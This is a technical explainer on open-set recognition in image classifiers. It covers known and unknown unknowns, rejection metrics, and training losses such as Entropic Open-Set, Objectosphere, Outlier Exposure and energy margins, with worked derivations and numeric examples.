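# Known unknowns and unknown unknowns: why background training data helps a classifier reject some unfamiliar inputs but not others

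## The two kinds of unknown input and how rejection is measured

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Its developers train it on labelled examples of those classes and usually test it on new examples of the same classes. In use, though, it almost always receives pictures before long that belong to no class on the list. Open-set recognition is the task of labelling the pictures that do belong and rejecting the others. One common way to prepare a deep network for this task is to add background examples to its training data. These are pictures from outside the list, which the network learns to reject. The network then rejects new pictures of the same kinds well, but it often still gives confident labels to pictures of other unfamiliar kinds.

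Handwritten digits are the simplest case. Networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, label more than 99% of new digits correctly. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2022) points out that this figure doesn't account for images that aren't digits. Such a network has only ten outputs, one for each digit, so it labels even a handwritten Q as a digit.

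### Rejection by a threshold on the softmax score

The layers of the network turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers, the feature vector $F(x)$. From that vector the final layer computes one raw output per class, the logit $l_c(x)$, as a weighted sum. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive scores that add up to one:

$$S_c(x) = \frac{e^{l_c(x)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{l_{c'}(x)}}$$

The classifier labels the image with the highest-scoring class. To allow rejection, a developer picks a threshold $\theta$. The system keeps the label if the highest score exceeds $\theta$ and rejects the image otherwise. This method assumes that an image from an unfamiliar class will spread its score over all ten digits, so that no single score is high.

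A small calculation shows why the hope often fails. Suppose a clear 3 produces a logit of 5 for its own class and 0 for the other nine. Since $e^5$ is about 148.4, the top score is 148.4/157.4, or 0.94. Now suppose the Q produces much lower logits, 1 for one digit and −4 for the rest. The gap is still five, so the top score is still 0.94. Softmax keeps the differences between logits but discards their overall level, which here was the only sign that the Q was unfamiliar.

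Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trace this observation to a 1990 paper on character recognition by Ofer Matan and colleagues, who added a constant $e^{\alpha}$ to the denominator. The constant acts like an eleventh output with a fixed logit. With $\alpha = 3$, the clear digit in the example above scores 0.84 and the Q only 0.12. This works only if unfamiliar inputs have low logits, and some have high ones. For example, "fooling" images, which researchers construct to drive up the output for one class, get very high scores even though people see nothing recognizable in them.

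Networks can also be confident about ordinary unfamiliar images. Dhamija and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly a digit network spreads its softmax scores. Entropy is zero when one class gets the whole score and about 2.3 when ten classes get equal scores. Unknown characters averaged 0.32, which is well above the 0.015 for real digits but much closer to zero than to 2.3. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, show a photograph of rocks that a large image network labels "baseball". They write that a threshold rejects uncertain predictions, but only a small fraction of inputs from unknown classes produce them. Their alternative, OpenMax, replaces softmax with a layer that also estimates the probability that an input is unknown. Many methods that train on background examples still use a threshold and try to make it work better. The Entropic Open-Set loss, for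 instance, trains the network to give all classes equal softmax scores on every background example.

### Which unknowns are known

Dhamija and colleagues start from the set $\mathcal{Y}$ of all classes that an input could belong to, which they take to be infinite, and divide it in three:

- $\mathcal{C}$, the known classes, which the network should recognise. For the digit network these are the ten digits.
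- $\mathcal{B}$, the background classes or known unknowns, which the network should reject and which have examples in the training data.
- $\mathcal{A} = \mathcal{Y} \setminus (\mathcal{C} \cup \mathcal{B})$, the unknown unknowns, which the network should also reject but which first turn up at test time.

Both $\mathcal{C}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ are finite, so $\mathcal{A}$ stays infinite no matter how many kinds of background a developer collects. Membership in $\mathcal{B}$ depends on the kind of input, so if the training set contains handwritten letters, a letter from a new writer is a known unknown even though the network has never processed that image.

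Whether an unfamiliar input is a known unknown or an unknown unknown depends on the network's training data rather than on the image alone. Suppose one digit network is trained with letters as its background examples and another with photographs of animals and vehicles. A handwritten Q is a known unknown for the first network and an unknown unknown for the second. Even a digit can be an unknown unknown if it is left out of training. In *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) give an example in which the known classes are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9 and the background examples are the letters Z, I, J, Q and U. The remaining digits then belong to $\mathcal{A}$.

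*Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther, Cruz and colleagues, 2017) gives a more practical example, an airport camera that compares faces with a watch-list of criminals. Airport staff pass the camera every day, so the operator can add their photographs to the training data as people to ignore, which makes them known unknowns. Passengers who are not on the list are unknown unknowns. The distinction depends on the training data, so a passenger who took a job at the airport would become a known unknown once the system was retrained with their photographs.

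The boundary between known unknowns and unknown unknowns is less sharp when the background data is a large, unsorted image collection. Geng and colleagues allow for such data by defining known unknowns as labelled negatives that need not form meaningful classes. It is easy to tell whether a new symbol belongs to a kind in a set of handwritten letters, but for an unsorted collection the answer may depend on how finely one divides kinds, which makes "unseen" partly a matter of judgement.

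### Where the terms come from

Engineers used the expression "unknown unknowns" before machine learning researchers did. A 1982 *New Yorker* article on the aerospace industry gave the example of metal fatigue, which caused the de Havilland Comet crashes of the 1950s. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase famous in 2002.

In recognition research, the vocabulary developed around one group, the Vision and Security Technology Lab at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs. Its publications include the 2013 paper by Walter Scheirer and colleagues that formalised open-set recognition, and a 2014 follow-up by Scheirer, Lalit Jain and Terrance Boult, *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, which later authors credit with the basic division of classes. The lab argues for open-set methods on the grounds that a developer may gather tens of thousands of positive classes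 but cannot gather all possible negatives. Bendale and Boult applied the distinction to deep networks, noting that one can always train an "other" class on known unknowns but can never train on every possible unknown object. Günther and colleagues then introduced the terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" to biometrics.

Geng and colleagues completed the grid with a fourth cell, "unknown known" classes, which have no training images but for which the developer has some side-information, such as a list of attributes. For example, a network trained without pictures of zebras might still have the description "horse-shaped, striped". Researchers never settled on a meaning for this fourth term. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses the same four names but applies "unknown known" to test images from the known classes. Both surveys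 use "known unknown" and "unknown unknown" in the same way.

### A second meaning of the same words

Another line of work uses both terms for a model's mistakes. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) follows Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost in calling a low-confidence error a known unknown and a high-confidence error an unknown unknown. In its example, a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures of white cats, brown cats and black dogs. Colour alone separates the two classes in training, so the classifier labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence. The dog belongs to a known class, so in open-set recognition it would not count as an unknown.

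| Input | Meaning in open-set recognition | Meaning in Lakkaraju and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A white dog, confidently labelled "cat" | Known class | Unknown unknown |
| A smudged 4, labelled "9" with a low score | Known class | Known unknown |
| A letter of a kind in the background data, confidently labelled "0" | Known unknown | Unknown unknown |
| A letter of a kind absent from training, labelled "0" with a low score | Unknown unknown | Known unknown |

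Under the open-set meaning, the training data determines which inputs are unknown unknowns before the test begins, so a researcher can measure what share of them the network rejects. Under the other meaning, the share that a confidence threshold rejects is close to zero by definition, because an input counts as an unknown unknown only if it gets a high score. Some texts blend the two meanings. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines known unknowns by low confidence and unknown unknowns by their absence from the training data, and adds that predictions for the latter are generally overconfident and false. That last part is an empirical claim, and including it in the definition hides the cases in which a network does reject something new. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* states that "uncertain is not unknown", which separates low confidence from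 absence from the training data.

Palechor and colleagues consider the term "known unknown" "more confusing than helpful" and write "negative classes" instead. This reserves "unknown" for classes absent from training and avoids applying it to classes the network has seen in thousands of training examples. "Background examples" and "auxiliary outliers" are other names for the same training material.

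### Two ways to score a classifier

A test of rejection needs known-class inputs, unwanted inputs and an acceptance score for each input, here the highest softmax score. The most common summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen known-class input gets a higher acceptance score than a randomly chosen unwanted one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance performance. The AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it measures only how well the scores separate known from unwanted inputs. Palechor and colleagues object that a digit network could label every 4 as a 9 without lowering its AUROC.

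Dhamija and colleagues proposed a pair of rates that includes the label. They adapted it from face recognition, where researchers plot correct identifications against false alarms. Write $\mathcal{D}_c$ for the known-class test inputs, $\mathcal{D}_u$ for the unwanted ones and $\hat{c}$ for the true class of an input. In the form that Palechor and colleagues use, the correct classification rate (CCR) and the false positive rate (FPR) at threshold $\theta$ are

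$$\mathrm{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{|\{x \in \mathcal{D}_c : \arg\max_c S_c(x) = \hat{c} \ \text{and}\ S_{\hat{c}}(x) > \theta\}|}{|\mathcal{D}_c|}$$

$$\mathrm{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{|\{x \in \mathcal{D}_u : \max_c S_c(x) > \theta\}|}{|\mathcal{D}_u|}$$

The CCR at an FPR of 0.01 is measured with the threshold set so that 1% of the unwanted inputs pass. It is the fraction of known-class inputs that pass this threshold and are classified correctly. With the threshold at zero, the CCR is the ordinary accuracy on the known classes.

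Ten invented inputs show how far the two measures can part. Five are digits and five are letters, in order of their highest softmax score:

| Input | Highest score | Label given |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Digit 4 | 0.98 | 9 (wrong) |
| Letter O | 0.97 | 0 |
| Digit 7 | 0.95 | 7 |
| Digit 3 | 0.93 | 3 |
| Digit 8 | 0.90 | 8 |
| Letter S | 0.85 | 5 |
| Letter B | 0.70 | 8 |
| Letter K | 0.55 | 4 |
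| Letter M | 0.40 | 7 |

There are 25 ways to pair a digit with a letter. The 1 and the 4 outscore all five letters, which gives ten pairs in the right order. The 7, the 3 and the 8 each outscore every letter except the O, which gives twelve more. The AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 0.88, which many would call good. With only five letters, an FPR of at most 0.1 means accepting none of them, so the threshold has to rise to 0.97 to keep out the O. Excluding this one letter also rejects three of the five digits. One of the two remaining digits has the wrong label, so the CCR is 1/5, or 0.2. If the user can tolerate accepting one letter in five, the threshold drops to 0.85, all five digits pass and the CCR rises to 0.8.

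Real networks behave in much the same way. Dhamija and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits alone, with no background examples, and tested it against three sets of unwanted images. Its CCR was as follows:

| Unwanted images | FPR 0.1 | FPR 0.01 | FPR 0.001 | FPR 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari characters | 0.901 | 0.078 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| NotMNIST, letters in many typefaces | 0.829 | 0.495 | 0.340 | 0.000 |
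| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 0.964 | 0.929 | 0.862 | 0.768 |

Devanagari looks like an easier test than NotMNIST at an FPR of 0.1, but it is far harder at 0.01. Letting through only about ten of the 10,032 Devanagari characters requires a threshold so high that no correctly labelled digit passes. The low-FPR columns matter wherever unwanted inputs far outnumber wanted ones. If 50,000 passengers walk past the airport camera in a day, an FPR of 0.1 means 5,000 false alarms and an FPR of 0.001 means 50. The AUROC is still widely used, though. *GHOST*, a recent method for large-scale open-set recognition, treats it as a standard metric alongside the area under the curve of CCR against FPR.

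A developer cannot learn from either measure where to set the threshold. An experimenter who reports CCR at a fixed FPR uses the unwanted test inputs to find the threshold, but a developer has no unknown unknowns before release. Bendale and Boult saw the same difficulty in calibrating a rejection threshold, since the right value depends on the unknown unknowns.

The FPR also depends on which unwanted inputs go into $\mathcal{D}_u$. Dhamija and colleagues' text says the rate covers both known and unknown unknowns, but their formula counts only unknown unknowns. If a network accepts 1% of known unknowns and 19% of unknown unknowns, the FPR is 10% on an equal mixture and 19% on unknown unknowns alone. Günther and colleagues avoided this problem by building three test sets from a public collection of face photographs: known people with known unknowns, known people with unknown unknowns, and all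 three groups together. Koch, Riess and Köhler (2023), in *LORD*, call an evaluation "biased" if its test set includes known unknowns and "unbiased" if it leaves them out. The biased version may suit the airport, where staff walk past the camera every day. They warn that it is too optimistic for a phone that unlocks by face, where almost every stranger is new to the system.

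## How background examples change a network

Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the output for each training example is from a target. For a picture of a 3, the target is for the class "3" to receive the whole softmax score. The usual loss for an image of class $c$ is therefore $-\log S_c(x)$, which approaches zero as $S_c(x)$ approaches one. A background example belongs to none of the classes, so the developer must choose a target for it. Methods that train on background examples differ mainly in this choice, and each choice moves the feature vectors of those examples to a different place.

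### The garbage class

The simplest target is one extra class, which developers call the garbage class or background class. Its forerunner needs no background examples. *Handwritten character recognition using neural network architectures* (Matan, Kiang and colleagues, 1990) added a constant, $e^{\alpha}$, to the softmax denominator and interpreted it as an output for "none of the above". According to Dhamija and colleagues, the constant also affects training. A digit whose logit is below $\alpha$ has a higher loss, so training pushes the logits of real digits above $\alpha$.

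In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun and colleagues (1998) included a similar constant in a loss for digit networks. Their network outputs a penalty for each class, which is low when an image's features lie close to a stored pattern for that class. The loss lowers the penalty of the correct class and raises the others. The constant, which is positive and represents a "rubbish" class, keeps training from raising penalties that are already very large. LeCun and colleagues also argued that such outputs are suited to rejecting non-characters, because each one responds only within a bounded region and unusual inputs are likely to fall outside those regions.

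The modern garbage class replaces the constant with a trainable output. The network computes its logit like that of any other class, as $l_g(x) = W_g \cdot F(x)$ with weights $W_g$, and the loss for a background example is $-\log S_g(x)$. Object detectors commonly use a class like this. One part of the detector proposes regions of a photograph that may contain an object, and another classifies each region. Many proposed regions contain nothing of interest, so the classifier learns a background class from them.

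Each training step on a background example raises the garbage logit and lowers the others. The loss never reaches zero, because $S_g(x)$ equals one only if the gap between the logits is infinite. Training therefore keeps pushing the feature vectors of background examples outward, in directions where the garbage logit exceeds the others.

All these vectors have to end up in the same part of feature space. If there are no bias terms, which are constants added to the logits whatever the input, the garbage class wins when

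$$(W_g - W_c) \cdot F(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every known class } c$$

If two feature vectors satisfy these inequalities, so does every point on the straight line between them, so the garbage class occupies one unbroken region. Dhamija and colleagues regard this as a limitation because the network must place every background example in that region, however closely it resembles a known class. For example, a handwritten O looks much like a 0, and an S looks much like a 5. The network has to find features that bring the O and the S together while keeping each apart from the digit it resembles.

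Dhamija and colleagues illustrated the result with LeNet++, a small digit network whose feature vector has two numbers, so each image can be plotted as a point on a plane. The ten digits form lobes that point outward from the origin. They trained the garbage class on handwritten Latin letters and tested the network on Devanagari, a script absent from training. Most Devanagari characters landed in the garbage region, and many others landed near the origin. When there are no biases, the zero vector gives all eleven outputs the same logit and a score of about 0.09 each, so a threshold can still reject these images. The harmful cases were the Devanagari characters that landed far from the origin in the neighbouring digit lobes and received high scores for a digit.

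A developer who relies on a garbage class assumes that good results on the training background extend to all other unknown inputs. As Dhamija and colleagues state it, the assumption is that if the garbage score is close to one for every background example in training, it exceeds every known-class score for every unknown unknown. They note that this is true by construction on common detection benchmarks such as PASCAL and MS-COCO, but may not be true outside them.

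Apple's Newton MessagePad, a handheld computer of the 1990s that read hand-printed text, used an early alternative to the garbage class. Its software grouped pen strokes into possible characters, but many of the groups were wrong, such as half of one letter joined to part of the next. In *Effective Training of a Neural Network Character Classifier for Word Recognition*, Yaeger, Lyon and Webb describe training the classifier on these invalid groups with a target of zero for every output, which they called negative training.

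Yaeger and colleagues had to limit the strength of training on invalid groups, because a piece of a larger character can look exactly like a real I, 1 or O. They multiplied the learning rate for these groups by 0.2 to 0.5 and trained on each group only 5% to 30% of the time. Accuracy fell slightly on single characters but rose considerably on whole words.

Softmax scores always add up to one, so the target can't be zero for every class. The closest substitute is to give every class an equal score, which is 0.1 each for ten classes.

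### The Entropic Open-Set loss

Dhamija and colleagues built the Entropic Open-Set loss on this target. They kept the usual loss for known-class examples and changed it only for the background. With $C$ known classes, the loss is

$$J_E(x) = \begin{cases} -\log S_c(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is a training example of class } c \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{C}\displaystyle\sum_{c=1}^{C} \log S_c(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is a background example} \end{cases}$$

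The network has no extra output for unknown inputs. Dhamija and colleagues reason that nothing is known about which classes or features an unknown input should have, so the output should have maximum entropy.

The effect of the loss on each logit follows from a short derivation. Substituting the softmax formula into the background case gives

$$J_E(x) = \log \sum_{c'=1}^{C} e^{l_{c'}(x)} - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} l_c(x)$$

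The derivative of the first term with respect to a logit $l_k$ is the softmax score $S_k$, and the derivative of the second is $1/C$. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial J_E}{\partial l_k} = S_k(x) - \frac{1}{C}$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient, which lowers the logit of any class scoring above $1/C$ and raises the logit of any class scoring below it. The gradient is zero only when every score equals $1/C$. Because the loss is convex in the logits, it reaches its minimum, $\log C$, at this point. Dhamija and colleagues prove the same result by showing that any small departure from equal scores increases the loss.

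Take a network with three known classes and a background example whose logits are 4, 1 and 0:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Softmax score | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| Gradient | +0.603 | −0.287 | −0.316 |
| Logit after a step of size 1 | 3.40 | 1.29 | 0.32 |
| New softmax score | 0.857 | 0.104 | 0.039 |

The step lowers the loss from $\log 58.32 - 5/3$, or about 2.40, to 1.88. The minimum is $\log 3$, about 1.10. In practice, training changes the weights rather than the logits directly, so it also moves the feature vector away from $W_1$, the weights of the overconfident class, and towards $W_2$ and $W_3$.

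The three gradients add to zero, so the step leaves the average logit at 5/3. The gradients add to zero for any logits because the loss depends only on the differences between them. Logits of (10, 10, 10) have the same minimal loss as (0, 0, 0). The Entropic Open-Set loss therefore evens out the logits but, like softmax, does not constrain their overall level.

### From equal scores to short feature vectors

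Dhamija and colleagues connect equal scores to the length of the feature vector, $\lVert F(x) \rVert$. Their Theorem 1 covers networks without bias terms in the final layer. Each logit is then $W_c \cdot F(x)$, so a zero feature vector makes every logit zero, which makes all scores equal and minimizes the loss for a background example. With bias terms the result can fail, because a zero feature vector leaves the biases as the logits, and these may differ.

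Any feature vector that gives all classes the same logit has minimal loss, not just the zero vector. Suppose the weights of three classes are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0). The third feature affects no logit, so the vector (0, 0, 50) also produces three logits of zero. Large networks can have many such vectors. Dhamija and colleagues' ResNet-18, a deeper network that sorts photographs into ten classes, has 1,024 features. Making ten logits equal imposes nine linear conditions, which leave at least 1,015 dimensions free.

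A small change in the direction of a long vector of this kind can make the scores very unequal. Tilting (0, 0, 50) by about three degrees to (2.5, 0, 50) changes the logits to 2.5, 0 and −2.5 and raises the highest score from 0.33 to 0.92. The same tilt applied to (0, 0, 1) raises the highest score only to 0.35. A short feature vector gives nearly equal scores whichever way it points.

The Objectosphere loss makes short vectors an explicit target by adding a penalty on length:

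$$J_R(x) = J_E(x) + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert F(x) \rVert,\, 0)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is a known-class example} \\[4pt] \lVert F(x) \rVert^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is a background example} \end{cases}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the length of the feature vector counts relative to the scores, and $\xi$ is the minimum length for known classes. With $\xi = 50$, a digit whose feature vector has length 30 adds a penalty of $400\lambda$, while one with length 60 adds nothing. A letter in the background data adds $900\lambda$ at length 30, and its penalty is zero only when the length is zero. The known classes therefore end up outside a sphere of radius $\xi$, and the background examples collect at its centre.

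Theorem 2 states that, without bias terms, the combined loss for a background example is minimised only at $F(x) = 0$. This follows from Theorem 1 in one step, because the zero vector minimises both parts of the loss and any other vector has a positive length penalty. The vector (0, 0, 50) therefore no longer minimises the loss.

The two losses also require less of the features than a garbage class does. The regions of all known classes meet at the origin, so the feature vector of a background letter O can point in the same direction as that of a digit 0, as long as the O's vector is short. Dhamija and colleagues suggest that this might let the network use its capacity for the known classes instead of learning special features for inputs it should reject.

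The acceptance score can also use the length of the feature vector. Dhamija and colleagues proposed thresholding $S_c(x) \cdot \lVert F(x) \rVert$ instead of the softmax score alone, which helped the ResNet-18 but not the network with two features. *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.objectosphere*, from a software library for detecting unfamiliar inputs, implements the length penalties on the features as published but multiplies the softmax score by the length of the logit vector. For the vector (0, 0, 50) above, the published score is 16.7 and the library's is zero.

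This extra control requires a developer to choose both $\lambda$ and $\xi$. Dhamija and colleagues recommend training with about half of the background classes and checking candidate values on the other half, which adds computation. Raising $\xi$ alone doesn't necessarily improve the separation between known and unknown inputs, because it tends to lengthen the feature vectors of unknown inputs as well.

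### Measured entropy and feature length

The idea of using length came from Dhamija and colleagues' observation that, even in an ordinary network trained on digits alone, unfamiliar characters usually had shorter feature vectors than digits. The usual loss partly explains this. Once the network classifies a digit correctly, doubling the length of its feature vector doubles every gap between the logits, which raises the top score and lowers the loss. For example, logits of (4, 1, 0) give a top score of 0.936, while (8, 2, 0) give 0.997. Training on digits therefore tends to lengthen their vectors, but it puts no such pressure on characters outside the training data.

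The table below gives the averages that Dhamija and colleagues measured on new digits and on kinds of characters absent from training. The networks with the two open-set losses were trained with handwritten letters as background examples, and the ordinary softmax network was trained without any. The figure after ± is the standard deviation. The highest possible entropy with ten classes is 2.30.

| Training loss | Entropy, digits | Entropy, unseen characters | Feature length, digits | Feature length, unseen characters |
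|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.015 ± 0.084 | 0.318 ± 0.312 | 94.90 ± 27.47 | 32.27 ± 18.47 |
| Entropic Open-Set | 0.050 ± 0.159 | 1.984 ± 0.394 | 50.14 ± 17.36 | 1.50 ± 2.50 |
| Objectosphere | 0.056 ± 0.168 | 2.031 ± 0.432 | 76.80 ± 28.55 | 2.19 ± 4.73 |

Under ordinary training, digits had feature vectors almost three times as long as those of unseen characters. The standard deviations are large enough for the two groups to overlap, so length alone would have been an unreliable test. The Entropic Open-Set loss increased the ratio to about 33, although it contains no penalty on length. It also shortened the digits' vectors from an average of 95 to 50, so the difference between the groups shrank from about 63 to 49. The Objectosphere loss counteracts this with a minimum length, which raised the average for digits to 77 and the difference to about 75, with a ratio of 35.

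The entropies changed in the same direction. Scores for unseen characters went from fairly confident to nearly even, while entropy for real digits rose slightly. Most of the change for unseen characters came from the equal-scores target, since adding the length penalty raised their average entropy only from 1.98 to 2.03.

These measurements come from the network with two features, where the Objectosphere loss should have only a small advantage. With ten weight vectors pointing in different directions on a plane, the zero vector is normally the only feature vector that gives equal logits, so the Entropic Open-Set loss already has the unique minimum that the length penalty is meant to guarantee. Dhamija and colleagues report that for some random starting weights, the Entropic Open-Set loss performed as well as the Objectosphere loss or better, and they suspect that the narrow feature space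 is the reason. The unseen characters are also quite similar to the handwritten letters used as background, and the gains are smaller for some other combinations of background and test images.

### Outlier Exposure

Dhamija and colleagues picked background classes for each experiment. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, instead used large, varied collections that were easy to download. For a classifier, their objective is

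$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log S_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log S_c(x')\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}$ is the known-class training data, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}$ is the collection of outliers and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The expression in the second pair of brackets is the background case of $J_E$. Hendrycks and colleagues credit the equal-scores target to a 2018 paper by Kimin Lee and colleagues, who applied it to artificially generated images. The gradient for an outlier is the one derived above multiplied by $\lambda$. For logits of (4, 1, 0) and $\lambda = 0.5$, the gradient for the largest logit is 0.301 instead of 0.603.

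The weight controls the trade-off with classification. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, which left accuracy on the known classes almost unchanged. They chose these values using separate validation outliers rather than the kinds of input they later used to test the network.

In most of their experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues took a trained classifier and continued its training with outliers, for ten passes through the data for images and two for text. For classifiers of small photographs, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web. They removed the images that also appeared in the known-class datasets. For text classifiers, the outliers were sentences from Wikipedia. Training with outliers from the beginning sometimes worked even better than adding them later.

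More generally, the loss that Outlier Exposure uses on outliers depends on the score used for rejection. For networks with a separate output that estimates confidence, Hendrycks and colleagues trained that output to be low on outliers. For models that estimate how probable an input is, they used a ranking loss that separates the estimates for known data from those for outliers by a margin.

### Energy margins

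The equal-scores target leaves the level of the logits free. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained on that level directly. They summarise all the logits in one number, the energy:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{l_c(x)}$$

High logits mean low energy. In the earlier softmax calculation, the clear 3 and the handwritten Q both had a top score of 0.94, but their energies are −5.06 and −1.06. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 photograph and an unrelated picture of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

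To widen such gaps, Liu and colleagues add two penalties to the classification loss, with a weight of 0.1:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2\big]$$

The loss penalizes known-class examples when their energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$ and background examples when theirs is below $m_{\text{out}}$. The best margins for CIFAR-10 were $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$. An energy of −23 requires at least one of the ten logits to reach about 20.7, while an energy of −5 keeps every logit below 5. Like the Objectosphere loss, the two margins set a minimum response for known classes and a limit for the background, but they apply to the logits instead of the features. Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin on the difference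 between the known-class and background energies. The difference could be stable while the energies themselves kept drifting, and training went more smoothly with two margins.

The link to the Entropic Open-Set loss is a simple identity. For a background example,

$$J_E(x) = -E(x) - \bar{l}(x)$$

where $\bar{l}(x)$ is the average logit. Lowering $J_E$ therefore raises the energy only relative to the average logit, whereas the energy penalty raises it in absolute terms. Three sets of logits for a background example show the consequences, with $m_{\text{out}} = -5$ as in the CIFAR-10 experiments:

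| Logits | Highest softmax score | $J_E$ | Energy | Energy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.936 | 2.40 | −4.07 | 0 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 0.333 | 1.10 | −11.10 | 37.2 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.333 | 1.10 | −1.10 | 0 |

The energy penalty is zero for the first row, even though its softmax score is high, and large for the second, where the Entropic Open-Set loss is at its minimum. A network trained with energy margins should therefore use the energy as its acceptance score, as Liu and colleagues do. Both losses are at their minimum in the last row, where the logits are equal and low.

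The energy-margin loss conflicts only mildly with classification, because adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not its softmax scores. A sufficiently flexible network can therefore satisfy the margins and still label inputs correctly. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, classification error fell from 5.16% to just under 5% after training with energy margins.

### Inputs outside the training data

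*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) applies the same kind of margin to networks that classify linked items, such as the nodes of a graph. The paper states that its training objective "strictly guarantees" the desired separation between known-class and OOD examples "in the training set". The limit to the training set matters because every loss above is a sum or an average over training examples, with no term for kinds of input missing from both the known-class data and the background data.

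The theorems also apply only to the training data. Theorem 2 identifies the best feature vector for a background example used in training, but it doesn't determine the vector for a Devanagari character when the background consists of Latin letters. Dhamija and colleagues say the theory predicts the long vectors they measured for digits and the short ones for unseen characters. The prediction for unseen characters also requires assuming that the trained network treats Devanagari much as it treats the Latin letters.

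Two networks can have the same training loss but respond differently to an unfamiliar input. For example, let each input be a single number, with a known-class example at $x = 1$ and a background example at $x = 0$, and let each network compute a single feature. One network computes $F(x) = 60x$ and the other computes $F(x) = 60x(2 - x)$. Both give 60 for the known-class example and 0 for the background example, so with the same final layer they have the same loss under every method above, including Objectosphere. At $x = 2$, which was not in the training data, the first network's feature is 120, twice its value for the known class, while the second network's feature is 0, so it treats the input as background.

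## What background examples can teach in principle

The garbage class rests on the assumption that rejection carries over from the background examples to every unknown unknown. Dhamija and colleagues write it as a formula:

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{D}'_b:\ P(\mathcal{U} \mid x) \approx 1 \;\Longrightarrow\; \forall z \in \mathcal{D}_a,\ c \in \mathcal{C}:\ P(\mathcal{U} \mid z) > P(c \mid z)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}'_b$ is the background data used in training, $\mathcal{D}_a$ is the set of test inputs from unknown unknown classes, and $P(\mathcal{U} \mid x)$ is the network's estimated probability that $x$ belongs to none of the known classes. The formula doesn't require $x$ and $z$ to be related, so the implication can hold only if the background data represents the test inputs.

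More recent work still depends on this assumption. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that methods trained with auxiliary data assume the data represents real OOD inputs. *AP-OOD* (2026), which presents a detector for text, acknowledges that it is hard to find training outliers that fully represent those the detector will meet in use. A large and varied collection therefore serves as a stand-in.

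When the assumption fails, the cause could be too little data, a network that is too small, or the training target itself. We can isolate the target's effect by considering unlimited data and a network that can compute any function.

### The ideal output under the equal-scores loss

Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the density of known-class inputs at $x$, which measures how common they are there, and let $p_{\text{bg}}(x)$ be the density of background examples. Let $P(c \mid x)$ be the true probability of class $c$ for a known-class input that looks like $x$. With the Outlier Exposure objective, the point $x$ contributes

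$$-\,p_{\text{in}}(x) \sum_{c=1}^{C} P(c \mid x) \log S_c(x) \;-\; \lambda\, p_{\text{bg}}(x)\, \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \log S_c(x)$$

to the average loss. A network that can compute any function can choose its scores at each point separately, so it's enough to minimise this expression for one $x$ at a time. Each $\log S_c(x)$ appears with the total weight $p_{\text{in}}(x)P(c \mid x) + \lambda p_{\text{bg}}(x)/C$. The scores must add up to one, and under that constraint the sum is smallest when each score is proportional to its weight. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives

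$$S^*_c(x) = w(x)\,P(c \mid x) + \big(1 - w(x)\big)\frac{1}{C}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{bg}}(x)}$$

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves in Theorem 2 that the ideal output is a mixture of the true class probabilities and equal scores for all classes. The weight on the true class probabilities, $w(x)$, is the probability that an input at $x$ came from the known data if background examples are $\lambda$ times as common as known-class examples. The Entropic Open-Set loss has the same solution, with $\lambda$ equal to the number of background examples per known-class example.

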